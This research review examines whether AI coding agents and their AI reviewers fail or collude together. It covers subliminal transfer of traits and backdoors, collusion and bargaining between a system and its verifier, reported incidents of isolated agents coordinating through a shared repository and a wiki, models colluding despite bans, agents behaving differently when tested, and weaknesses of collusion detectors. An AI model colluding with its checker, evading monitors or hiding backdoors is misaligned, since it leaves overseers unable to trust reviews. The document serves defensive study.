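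The protocol is good at exposing a developer who claims to have used data that it left out, but an auditor checking for independence is usually worried that the developer is hiding extra data. The memorisation test can't find hidden data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% extra data, all of it code, to one stretch of training. The weights moved suspiciously far in that stretch, and retraining confirmed the mismatch. But a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would go undetected. Choi and colleagues say the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training starts.

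*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed proof that a model did not train on a given dataset as a topic for future research. Liu and Sharma's system, from September 2026, attempts such a proof. While the model trains, a program records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data used. The records form a signed, tamper-evident chain. The program also repeats a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. An auditor can then search the record for an exact passage to learn whether the model trained on it. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it increased training time by at most 19%.

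A 1% check works well when the hidden data affects many updates. If repeating an affected update always reveals that data was hidden, the check has a 95% chance of catching a developer who hides data in 300 updates, but only about a 10% chance if the data is confined to ten. Liu and Sharma spread the hidden data evenly in their tests, which makes detection easier. A reworded copy of a planted page would also count as absent. Because the recording program runs on the developer's own computers, the scheme assumes that the developer can't forge or alter it. Hardware attestation could shift that trust to a chip maker.

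### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could keep its data secret and the auditor wouldn't have to trust the developer's software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which the developer commits to its dataset and final weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the committed material. For example, they could ask how many documents contain a certain passage or something close to it, so the scheme could in principle prove that none do.

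The obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs of training is their cost. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that the largest such proofs cover fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model and take about 250 seconds per training step. It cites an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the cost of large-scale training by about 500,000.

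Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen pieces of the computation and using devices on the data centre's network to confirm that the computation took place. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. They haven't built the system, and expect a deployable prototype to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

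They propose checking content statistically. A public classifier would examine a random sample of the committed documents, and the developer would prove that it flags less than an agreed share. If the classifier flags none of 10,000 sampled documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would flag less than 0.03% of the dataset. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still be almost 300,000, so the check offers little protection against an attack that needs only a small, fixed number.

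### Testing the finished model for traces of its data

An auditor can run a membership test without the developer's help. The test checks whether a model predicts a text unusually well, which might mean that the model trained on it. But some texts are easy to predict anyway. To measure the false positive rate, the auditor would need a version of the same model trained without the text, and nobody has one. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) concludes for this reason that such tests can't prove that a model trained on particular data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds that they can't reliably rule it out either.

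The owner of a dataset can get better evidence by adding a random string to it before publication. The owner generates 1,000 random strings and picks one at random to add. A model that never trained on the data has only a one in 1,000 chance of assigning that string a higher probability than all the other 999. If both the system and its verifier do so, both have almost certainly trained on the dataset or a copy of it. A negative result is weak evidence that a model didn't train on the data, because the model may not have memorised the string, or the developer may have removed it and kept everything else.

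| Check | What it proves | Cost and scale so far | Can it show absence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary | What the developer claims | Very cheap at any scale | No |
| Commitment to a dataset | The dataset hasn't changed since the commitment | Very cheap at any scale | Only that an exact document is missing from the committed set |
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data very probably produced the model | 1.3% more computation plus retraining; up to 1 billion parameters | No, because small additions escape |
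| Training record (Liu and Sharma) | The declared data very probably produced the recorded updates | Up to 19% more training time; up to 2 billion parameters | Yes for exact text, unless the developer hides it in a few updates |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed data produced the weights | 250 seconds per fine-tuning step at 13 billion parameters | In principle |
| Membership test with a planted string | The model trained on the marked data | Cheap, if the model's probabilities are available | No |

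### Subliminal learning

Every check in the table looks for particular data or content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to the trait, an effect they named subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, in which experimenters tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on the continuations, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

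How much of the trait the student acquires depends on how the developer trains it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named cats 87% of the time when training could change the weights only in a very restricted way, and 3% of the time when training could change every weight freely. With 500,000 sequences, students trained without the restriction also developed a strong preference for cats. An auditor who examines only the data therefore can't predict how much of the trait a student will acquire.

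Unlike a love of cats, some traits might make a model a worse code reviewer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave teachers more complicated traits and trained students that shared the teacher's base model. One teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences answered such questions in French 23.5% of the time, but never answered in French when the question contained a man's name. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

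These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. The backdoor also passed through ordinary number sequences, but this took 4.5 million of them, and the French rate reached only 17%.

### Why shared starting weights should matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that the teacher and student have in common. In a simplified version of their argument, the student has weights w and the teacher has weights w + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the models' outputs differ by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this brings the student closer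 to the teacher, take the dot product with d:

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. Copying the teacher's numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher's weights as a whole, including the part of d that produces the love of cats. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its J is different, so the expression is no longer a square and the step could go in any direction relative to d.

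In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift. Unrelated models represent concepts along different directions, which would explain why the trait doesn't easily pass between them. When the researchers applied OLMo's shifts to OLMo, it became better at predicting its own trait-influenced text but worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences. They didn't train a student from one model family on text from the other in this test, so it supports the explanation but doesn't directly measure transfer.

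### Does the trait cross between unrelated models?

Dubiński and colleagues did train a student from another family. They taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained NVIDIA's Nemotron on its answers to unrelated questions. The Nemotron student counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a student of an ordinary Qwen teacher. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. When the teacher and student were both the Qwen model, the same kind of indirect training raised accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

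Feng and colleagues found weak transfer from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in a few percent. The Llama model had named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training, so training had a small effect. The much larger amount of data may explain why Feng and colleagues saw some transfer and Dubiński and colleagues saw none, although the traits also differed.

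Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small open models whose developers had varied one part of the training at a time, and retrained some themselves. This let them separate the effects of the starting weights, the order of the training data and the text itself. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted a run as showing transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in a control group.

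| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in probability among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 points |
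| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer still occurred after every change, so it doesn't require shared starting weights, though they make it much stronger. In the Pythia runs where both the starting weights and the data order differed, 5,010 students beat every control, too many to be explained by chance, which would rarely produce more than 586.

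The OLMo rows come closest to a direct test of separate training data. Training on different text cut the median rise from 9.6 points to 2.1 when the starting weights were the same, but only from 3.4 to 2.5 when they differed. If this holds for larger models, training on different text adds little protection against this kind of transfer for a verifier that already has its own lineage.

Some effects were much larger than the medians. In one Pythia run where both the weights and the data order differed, the animal's probability rose by 61.1 points. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after training so long that it damaged the students' general language ability, which a developer would probably notice. The OLMo students showed hardly any such damage.

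Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours. None of these studies tested whether a tendency to write or accept insecure code passes between large, unrelated models.

### Routes that depend less on shared weights

Tang and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on ordinary text that the students wrote. Here, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. In further tests with larger models and other model families, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

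This is partly because this method exposes the preference more directly. Even when the text contains no animals, the teacher gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability, and the student copies it. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply. Between two Pythia models of different sizes, it almost disappeared in one direction. A developer needs the teacher's probabilities to train this way, and can easily get them from its own models or open ones.

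Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait between model families. In an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher model with a hidden preference, for example for Catholicism, answered everyday questions. The team removed answers that seemed to refer to the preference, but students from other families still acquired it. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". With a stricter filter, students named Catholicism about half as often. At least part of the trait was therefore in the meaning of the text, which any model could learn from.

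An attacker may not need a model to write the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that filters an existing dataset of paired better and worse answers, keeping the pairs where giving the teacher model a trait most increases its preference for the better answer. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the trait in the teacher's own model and in four others, including Llama and Qwen models. If two vendors bought such a dataset, their models could acquire the same hidden trait despite having separate lineages.

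The same work offers a possible defence called SALVE, which searches for a prompt that would account for the patterns in a dataset. It recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait. Unlike the checks on exact text, this kind of search could be used by an auditor who doesn't know in advance which trait to look for.

### When separate data is worth requiring

Separate training data helps most when an attacker plants material in a dataset that only one developer uses. If an attacker hides a backdoor in the examples used to fine-tune a coding agent, a reviewer trained without those examples won't learn the backdoor from them. If the attacker publishes the material on the open web, both developers may collect it, in which case separate fine-tuning data won't help.

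A project that trains its own reviewer can also keep the coding agent's output and output probabilities out of the reviewer's training data. This matters most if the two share a base model, because then even lists of numbers can pass on a backdoor. It is still sensible if they don't, because ordinary text can carry traits between model families. The project can check its own records for this, but if the reviewer comes from an outside vendor, it has to rely on the vendor's word or on one of the more demanding proofs.

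Neither precaution removes false beliefs that both models learned from the web, or errors that come from a misleading task, like the geometric mistakes that Knight and Leveson's students shared.

The size of the benefit from separate training data is unknown, because the experiments on hidden traits measured how often models mentioned cats, answered in French or tried to cheat, and none measured how many errors a verifier accepted. Measuring the benefit would require training two reviewers that differ only in their data, one of them on the coding agent's output, and comparing how many of that agent's faulty patches each approves.

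## Collusion between a system and its verifier

A reviewer with a different lineage and training data from the coding agent may find a bug and approve the patch anyway, because both systems have the goal of getting it merged. This is collusion rather than unintentional leniency or a shared blind spot.

Collusion takes more than two systems that want the same thing. Suppose a coding agent hides a backdoor in a patch, and the reviewer is good enough to find it. For the reviewer to let it through on purpose, the pair needs:

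- A shared aim: both prefer that the backdoor gets in, or they can strike a bargain that leaves both better off if it does.
- Recognition: the reviewer can tell that the backdoor comes from a willing partner and isn't an accident, an outsider's attack or an auditor's test.
- A plan: both settle on the same course of action, such as which flaws to let through and when.
- A reason not to defect: the reviewer expects to do better by keeping quiet than by reporting the backdoor.

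Collusion fails if any one of these is missing, so an auditor doesn't have to remove all four.

AI agents have already worked together in ways their developers didn't intend. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava et al., 2026) describes two incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an internal package repository they could all write to, and used it as a message board to organise a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September, investigators reported that agents had made about 17,000 edits to a public wiki, mainly to help each other with their tasks. Nobody yet knows how those agents all came to use the same wiki.

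### The case that designers can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler argued in 2022, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for systems far more capable than people. Collusion is easy among a few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly, but hard among many systems with different histories and opposing objectives, especially if they have few channels between them, make each decision only once and know little about their situation.

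Drexler points out that good engineering already favours most of these conditions. Developers who want reliable answers will ask several different systems for proposals and several others for criticism. Any one critic can then expose a deception, so collusion works only if all of them join in. If ten critics each have an independent 50% chance of joining in, all ten will do so about once in 1,000 cases.

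That figure depends on the critics deciding independently. If there is a 10% chance that all the critics share a hidden aim, perhaps because they come from a common base model, adding more critics cannot bring the risk below 10%. A common cause sets the same kind of limit for honest mistakes. False alarms are another difficulty. If each critic independently objects to 5% of good plans, at least one of ten critics will object to about 40% of them. Someone who is not colluding then has to decide which objections to believe.

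Drexler also assumes that designers can control what information each system receives in training and in use. He argues only that designers can build groups of AI systems in which collusion would fail, not that every group is safe.

### The case that capable systems will collude anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks such arrangements will stop working once AI systems can reason well enough about each other. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines that an AI with a hidden goal of making staples designs a nanotechnology system, and another with a hidden goal of making paperclips checks the design. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can work out that this commitment is real, it does better by approving, and the two never need to exchange a message.

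The two systems in this example have different aims but can still collude by bargaining, so giving a verifier a different objective isn't enough to rule out collusion. A bargain is impossible only if every gain for one system is an equal loss for the other, and few pairs of goals are that directly opposed.

Yudkowsky adds that the checker must be able to verify the commitment, which he says excludes human-level intelligences, so his argument is about future systems. But he also gives a simpler version, in which the designer hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The offer is then part of the work, which a verifier has to read in order to check.

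*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* treats this kind of reasoning as plausible but unnecessary. It argues that better reasoners think more alike, so they can predict each other without inspecting code.

### Programs that read each other's code

Yudkowsky's argument is based on game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so if they play only once, two rational players both defect and get 1 point each.

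In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that chooses the player's move, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. For example, a program could cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise.

If both players submit it, both get 3 points. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable in a single game, without messages or trust.

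Exact matching is fragile, because an extra space in one program makes both defect. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would play against it and makes the same move. Two such programs always cooperate, even if different people wrote them, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Against a program that always defects, such a program cooperates only 5% of the time.

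A system and its verifier can cooperate in this way only if each can read the other's program, be sure that this program will make the decision, and predict what it will do. Separate weights, separate operators and secrecy each make a different one of these conditions harder to meet.

Separate weights make it harder for a system and its verifier to predict each other. A model that shares its partner's weights can use what it would do in the partner's place as a prediction, without reading any code. This prediction is imperfect because an agent and a reviewer have different prompts and see different information. If the weights differ, a model would have to predict its partner's behaviour by inspecting billions of unfamiliar numbers, which nobody can yet do reliably.

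When a separate operator runs the reviewer, the coding agent has no assurance about which program will review its work, because the operator can change the reviewer's prompt or replace its model the night before. Remote attestation could restore that assurance, since evidence that shows an auditor which reviewer is running would also show the coding agent. To guard against collusion, a project should therefore give attestation reports to the auditor and keep them from the checked system.

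Keeping the weights and prompts secret stops a system from reading its partner's code, but Yudkowsky's argument allows it to reason about what the code probably is, and it may not need to be certain. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability q that its partner will make the same choice it does, and that otherwise the partner will defect regardless. Cooperating earns 3q points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if q is above one third. If the reviewer loses 17 points when it cooperates and its partner defects, instead of getting 0, q has to be above 90%. An operator can therefore discourage collusion by keeping its systems uncertain about each other and heavily penalizing failed attempts.

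### Do language models coordinate without messages?

Today's models can't verify each other's commitments, but two copies often make the same choice without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Different versions of the task rewarded any valid answer, only answers that matched a partner's, or only answers that differed. The table shows how often partners gave the same answer.

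| Partners | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies matched 58% of the time even when they had no reason to, so most of their agreement required no strategy. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed what it wrote about the partner in its reasoning but had little effect on its answers.

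More reasoning doesn't seem to help models coordinate either. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, 2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice coordination questions from earlier experiments with people. Groups of models from one family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. But OpenAI's open models didn't coordinate better when they reasoned more, and sometimes did worse. Current models therefore seem to coordinate because they are alike. Yudkowsky's argument depends on each system working out what the other will do, and there is little sign of that in these experiments yet.

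A verifier that is similar to the system it checks can be predictable to that system even when it tries not to be. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, much as an inspector wins by looking where the cheat has hidden something. If a player's best strategy is to choose each side half the time, two copies that follow it independently in the same role will agree half the time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that copies that reasoned before choosing agreed at least 83% of the time in that role, with one exception among the models and games tested. Access to a source of random numbers reduced agreement to about half for some models, but copies of Gemma 4 still agreed 93% and 98% of the time in two versions of the game. A project that wants surprise inspections should let a random number generator choose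 the files directly.

Signals in text also pass more easily between copies of a model than between models from different families. In *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026), one model instance described two words and another, isolated instance had to work out which was the target. Pairs from different families succeeded in 40% to 83% of cases, depending on the pair, compared with 25% by chance. Copies succeeded every time, but only because the researchers had chosen word pairs on which copies had already succeeded. Both instances were told they were playing a game. Coordination failed in a few informal attempts with a receiver that wasn't told to look for a signal, which suggests that recognising a partner is an obstacle.

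### When the rules forbid cooperation

The instructions in these games told the models to coordinate or at least allowed it. Tan and colleagues tested what happens when the instructions forbid it. Copies of a model take a four-question quiz with invented answers, and each copy has private notes containing two of the answers. They share a wiki that has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find another's answer only by guessing the exact title of the page it is on. The instructions ban sharing answers or using anyone else's, and don't mention that the other participants are copies.

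The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer got it from another copy's page. Across five models, the average was 17% with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. A copy taking the quiz needs only one partner, so more copies give it more chances. If it has a 10% chance of meeting any particular partner, it has a 57% chance of meeting at least one of eight. Drexler argues that larger numbers make collusion harder, in a case where the colluders need every critic to join in and each extra critic makes success less likely.

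The effect depends strongly on model family. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B would choose the same page title 64% of the time, and two copies of Qwen3-8B would do so 30% of the time, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy would match only 5.4% of the time. Mixed groups colluded less than the average of the two unmixed groups. The gap was 15 percentage points with two copies of each model but only 6 points with eight of each, because each copy then had more copies of its own model to meet.

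Copies did better together because they chose the same titles. This doesn't show loyalty to copies, since the wiki didn't reveal who had written a page. Collusion also didn't rise with a model's general ability, as measured by a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. With 16 copies, Gemma 3 27B colluded in 73% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 62%, despite the ban. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the ban but did in 55% of cases without it. Two newer Claude models hardly ever colluded either way.

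Copying an answer from a wiki gives neither side much reason to betray the other. A market where firms set prices repeatedly is a better test of that condition. With the payoffs above, a player who defects gains 2 points now but loses 2 in every later round if the partner retaliates. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if the players expect at least one more round on average. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that pricing agents built on DeepSeek-R1 tended towards tacit collusion even when told not to collude. By contrast, a reviewer that judges each patch in a fresh session, and never learns what the agent does next, has no later rounds in which it could lose by defecting.

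*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that how readily models cooperate in such games also varies across providers and model generations. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one version of a model holds for the next.

There is also some evidence that models cover for each other in reviews. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites a study by Shi and colleagues in which agents that reviewed each other's work began to collude without being told to. The agents discussed it openly in their shared channel, where anyone reading could have noticed.

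### What each proxy takes away

| Proxy | Shared aim | Recognition | Plan | Reason not to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | No effect | May make it easier | No effect | Slightly weaker |
| Separate operators | Weaker if the aim comes from an operator | Weaker if the operator hides the author | Weaker if the operator closes shared channels | Much weaker |
| Separate lineage | Weaker if the aim comes from shared weights | Weaker | Weaker | Little effect |
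| Separate training data | Weaker if the aim comes from the data | Removes signals planted in unshared data | Removes plans planted in unshared data | Little effect |

Separate keys prevent the coding agent from approving its own patch, so it needs a reviewer to collude with, but they don't make one harder to find. A signature can even make collusion easier, because the reviewer can see exactly which agent wrote the patch. The project can avoid this by keeping the signature for its records and hiding the author from the reviewer. Signatures do make collusion a little riskier, because the project can see afterwards who approved a backdoor.

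A separate operator has the most influence over the incentive to keep quiet. It can reward accurate reports and submit test patches that contain backdoors, so that a reviewer never knows whether a backdoor comes from a partner or from the operator. It can also remove any files or message boards that the two systems share. But it can't easily remove an aim that a model acquired in training, and it doesn't make two copies of a model think differently. The copies in the quiz ran in separate sandboxes, linked only by the wiki, and they still met there.

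Separate lineage has the clearest experimental support. Different models agree less often than copies of the same model, choose different meeting places and misread more of each other's signals. But they still gave the same answer 52% of the time when rewarded for matching, far more often than people did. A different lineage also doesn't give the verifier a reason to report what it finds. If Yudkowsky is right that unrelated models will eventually be capable enough to bargain with each other, this protection will weaken.

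Separate training data matters most when someone has planted the collusion. For example, an attacker's pages could teach one model to insert a backdoor next to a rare phrase and another to approve any code containing that phrase. The models can then use the phrase both to recognize each other and to coordinate, and the reviewer needs no incentive to keep colluding because it has been trained to approve. This attack fails if the reviewer never trains on those pages or on text from a model that did. Separate data does little to prevent models from coordinating through obvious choices that any model can learn from ordinary text, such as naming a wiki page after the question.

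### Why collusion detectors can appear to work

No proxy removes all four conditions, so researchers have also tried to detect collusion directly. One approach is to train a probe on a model's activations to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. NARCBench, a published detector of this kind, achieved an AUC close to 1.

Mohsin and Rahman found that such detectors mostly pick up whether an agent has been told to collude. In the published tests, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had been told to, so Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. In their main task, a committee of three to eight agents discusses two options for four rounds and then votes, while some members secretly try to get the worse one chosen. The NARCBench probe did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers, with an AUC of 0.46. Their version of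 another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

A new probe trained with refusers among the honest examples reached an AUC of 1.00, but it could have been detecting a sentence in the refusers' prompts that said they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions from the model's input, the AUC fell to 0.61.

The timing of a test can also make a detector look better than it is. If researchers count only successful collusion and run the detector after the vote, the votes reveal which groups colluded. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUC of 0.99 after the vote, but detected nothing before it. The AUC of language models that read the discussion was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

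Comparing a probe with monitors that read only the conversation can also mislead. The probe may do better only because it has access to the secret instruction. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's option before the vote, so the conversation contained little to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught only 5% of attempts.

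An agent's decision to collude leaves some detectable trace. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts that let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. Without the instructions, the probe still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.73. The best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one discussion in 1,000 involves collusion, only about one in 23 of its alarms would be correct.

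Detecting an instruction is still useful if an attacker has inserted one into an agent's input. The probes also detected agents whose collusive goal came from fine-tuning rather than a prompt instruction. However, this test covered only ten scenarios, and the alarm thresholds didn't transfer well. On the unprompted collusion that Shi and colleagues recorded, the probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.89.

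All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The probes also need access to every agent's internal values, which a vendor doesn't provide if it offers its model only as an online service. Hiring a reviewer from a separate operator may therefore make collusion harder to arrange but also prevent the project from probing the reviewer for it.

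## Measuring joint failure directly and using checkers that are not language models

A project that can't inspect a vendor's model weights, training data or internal values can still estimate R, the coincident-failure ratio, for its own coding agent and reviewer. It can give the agent tasks with known answers and count how many of the agent's mistakes the reviewer accepts.

### How to estimate R

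Ghanem proposes a procedure, though he hasn't yet run it:

1. Give the agent tasks with known answers and keep every wrong output.
2. Collect errors that have nothing to do with the agent, such as bugs that someone else has planted in working programs.
3. Add correct outputs, so that a reviewer that rejects everything doesn't look good.
4. Run the reviewer on all of it. Work out what share of the agent's errors it accepts, and what share of the planted ones.
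5. Divide the miss rate on the agent's errors by the miss rate on the planted errors. The result is R.

If the reviewer accepts 44 of the agent's 100 wrong patches and 10 of 100 planted errors, R is 4.4. Ghanem wants a separate figure for each class of error, with its margin of uncertainty.

A high joint failure rate doesn't show what caused it. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI reviewers and a separate security tool all missed the same 23 vulnerabilities. If the reviewers had failed independently, they would probably have missed fewer than one in common. The vulnerabilities may have been hard to find, the marking criteria too strict, the AI judge wrong or the reviewers' training data too similar. A project that can't tell these explanations apart from the comparison can only try another reviewer and measure again.

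### Why planted errors alone mislead

Planted errors are easy to make, and whoever plants them knows the right answer. But on their own they give only the reviewer's general miss rate. Anyone who uses that rate to predict how many of the agent's errors the reviewer will miss assumes that R is 1.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) shows that that assumption can be badly wrong when a model checks itself. It presents the same error either as the model's own output or as someone else's. Han reports that 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they caught the same errors when the errors came from outside. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. A test that used only outside errors would have missed this problem.

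*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in scientific papers, also warns that real errors may look different from planted ones, and that some types may be much more common than others. It suggests estimating how common each type is from what AI reviewers find in real papers. If reviewers catch only 10% of a certain type, there are probably ten times as many as they report. This correction can't recover a type that reviewers never catch, and it will underestimate the number of errors if real ones are harder to catch than planted ones.

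Planted errors may not be an adequate substitute for a model's own mistakes, even when the two closely resemble each other. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on planted arithmetic errors that covered nearly all the mistakes the models made, but the models still didn't learn to correct their own mistakes.

The agent's own errors are therefore essential, but a good agent may make too few, and the agent in Sion and April's study made none.

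### How many trials are enough

Suppose a project runs 300 tasks and finds no joint failures. If the true rate were 1%, it would still have a 5% chance of finding none, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the project can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. At that rate, a project that handles 10,000 patches a year would accept 100 bad ones.

Observing no joint failures in n trials rules out joint failure rates above about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a project needs about 30,000 trials without a joint failure.

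Estimating R takes a lot of work too. If the agent gets 4% of its tasks wrong, collecting 100 errors takes about 2,500 tasks with known answers. The table shows how precise the estimate would be if the reviewer accepted 44% of the agent's errors and 10% of the planted ones:

| Tasks for the agent | Agent's errors | Planted errors | Estimated R | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 | 100 | 4.4 | 2.3 to 8.2 |
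| 2,500 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.4 | 3.3 to 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 4.4 | 3.5 to 5.5 |

Planting another 900 errors improves the estimate more than running another 7,500 tasks afterwards, and probably costs much less. But as agents improve, it takes more tasks to collect the errors they make themselves. An agent that gets one task in 1,000 wrong needs about 100,000 tasks to produce 100 errors.

The same collection of errors can show whether running the reviewer twice is worthwhile. Han's method needs only two verdicts on each of the agent's errors. If the reviewer accepts 30% of these errors on any one run, two independent runs would both accept 9%. If both runs actually accept 15.3%, the correlation between them is (0.153 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. The second run then catches about half of the errors that the first one missed, whereas an independent run would catch 70%.

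### What makes an estimate unreliable

An estimate of R applies only to the versions of the two systems that were measured. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic verifiers that developers use to train models. In one study, a verifier rejected 68% of a weak system's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger system's. The verifier was equally strict in both cases, but the stronger system's mistakes were harder to spot. A project therefore has to measure R again after every update, as Ghanem recommends.

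He also recommends keeping the test items secret and replacing them regularly. If they leak, someone can tune a system to do well on them without improving its ordinary work.

A system that recognises tests causes a more serious problem. Suppose a coding agent and its reviewer let a backdoor through in 1% of real tasks, but never when the agent realises it is being tested, which it does in 95% of test tasks. Joint failures occur in only 0.05% of test tasks, so a 300-task test has a 14% chance of showing at least one. A much larger test would measure the 0.05% rate precisely but provide little information about the 1% rate in real tasks.

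One remedy is to audit a random sample of real work after the agent has finished it. The agent can't predict which patches the auditor will pick, so it has no test to recognise. But real patches aren't labelled as safe or backdoored, so someone has to investigate each sampled patch and may overlook the same backdoor that the verifier missed.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and each model judges each claim separately. Exactly one claim is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have made the same error by accepting the false one.

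In one of the paper's examples, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction is visible. The test therefore proves that the models share errors on at least 6% of pairs.

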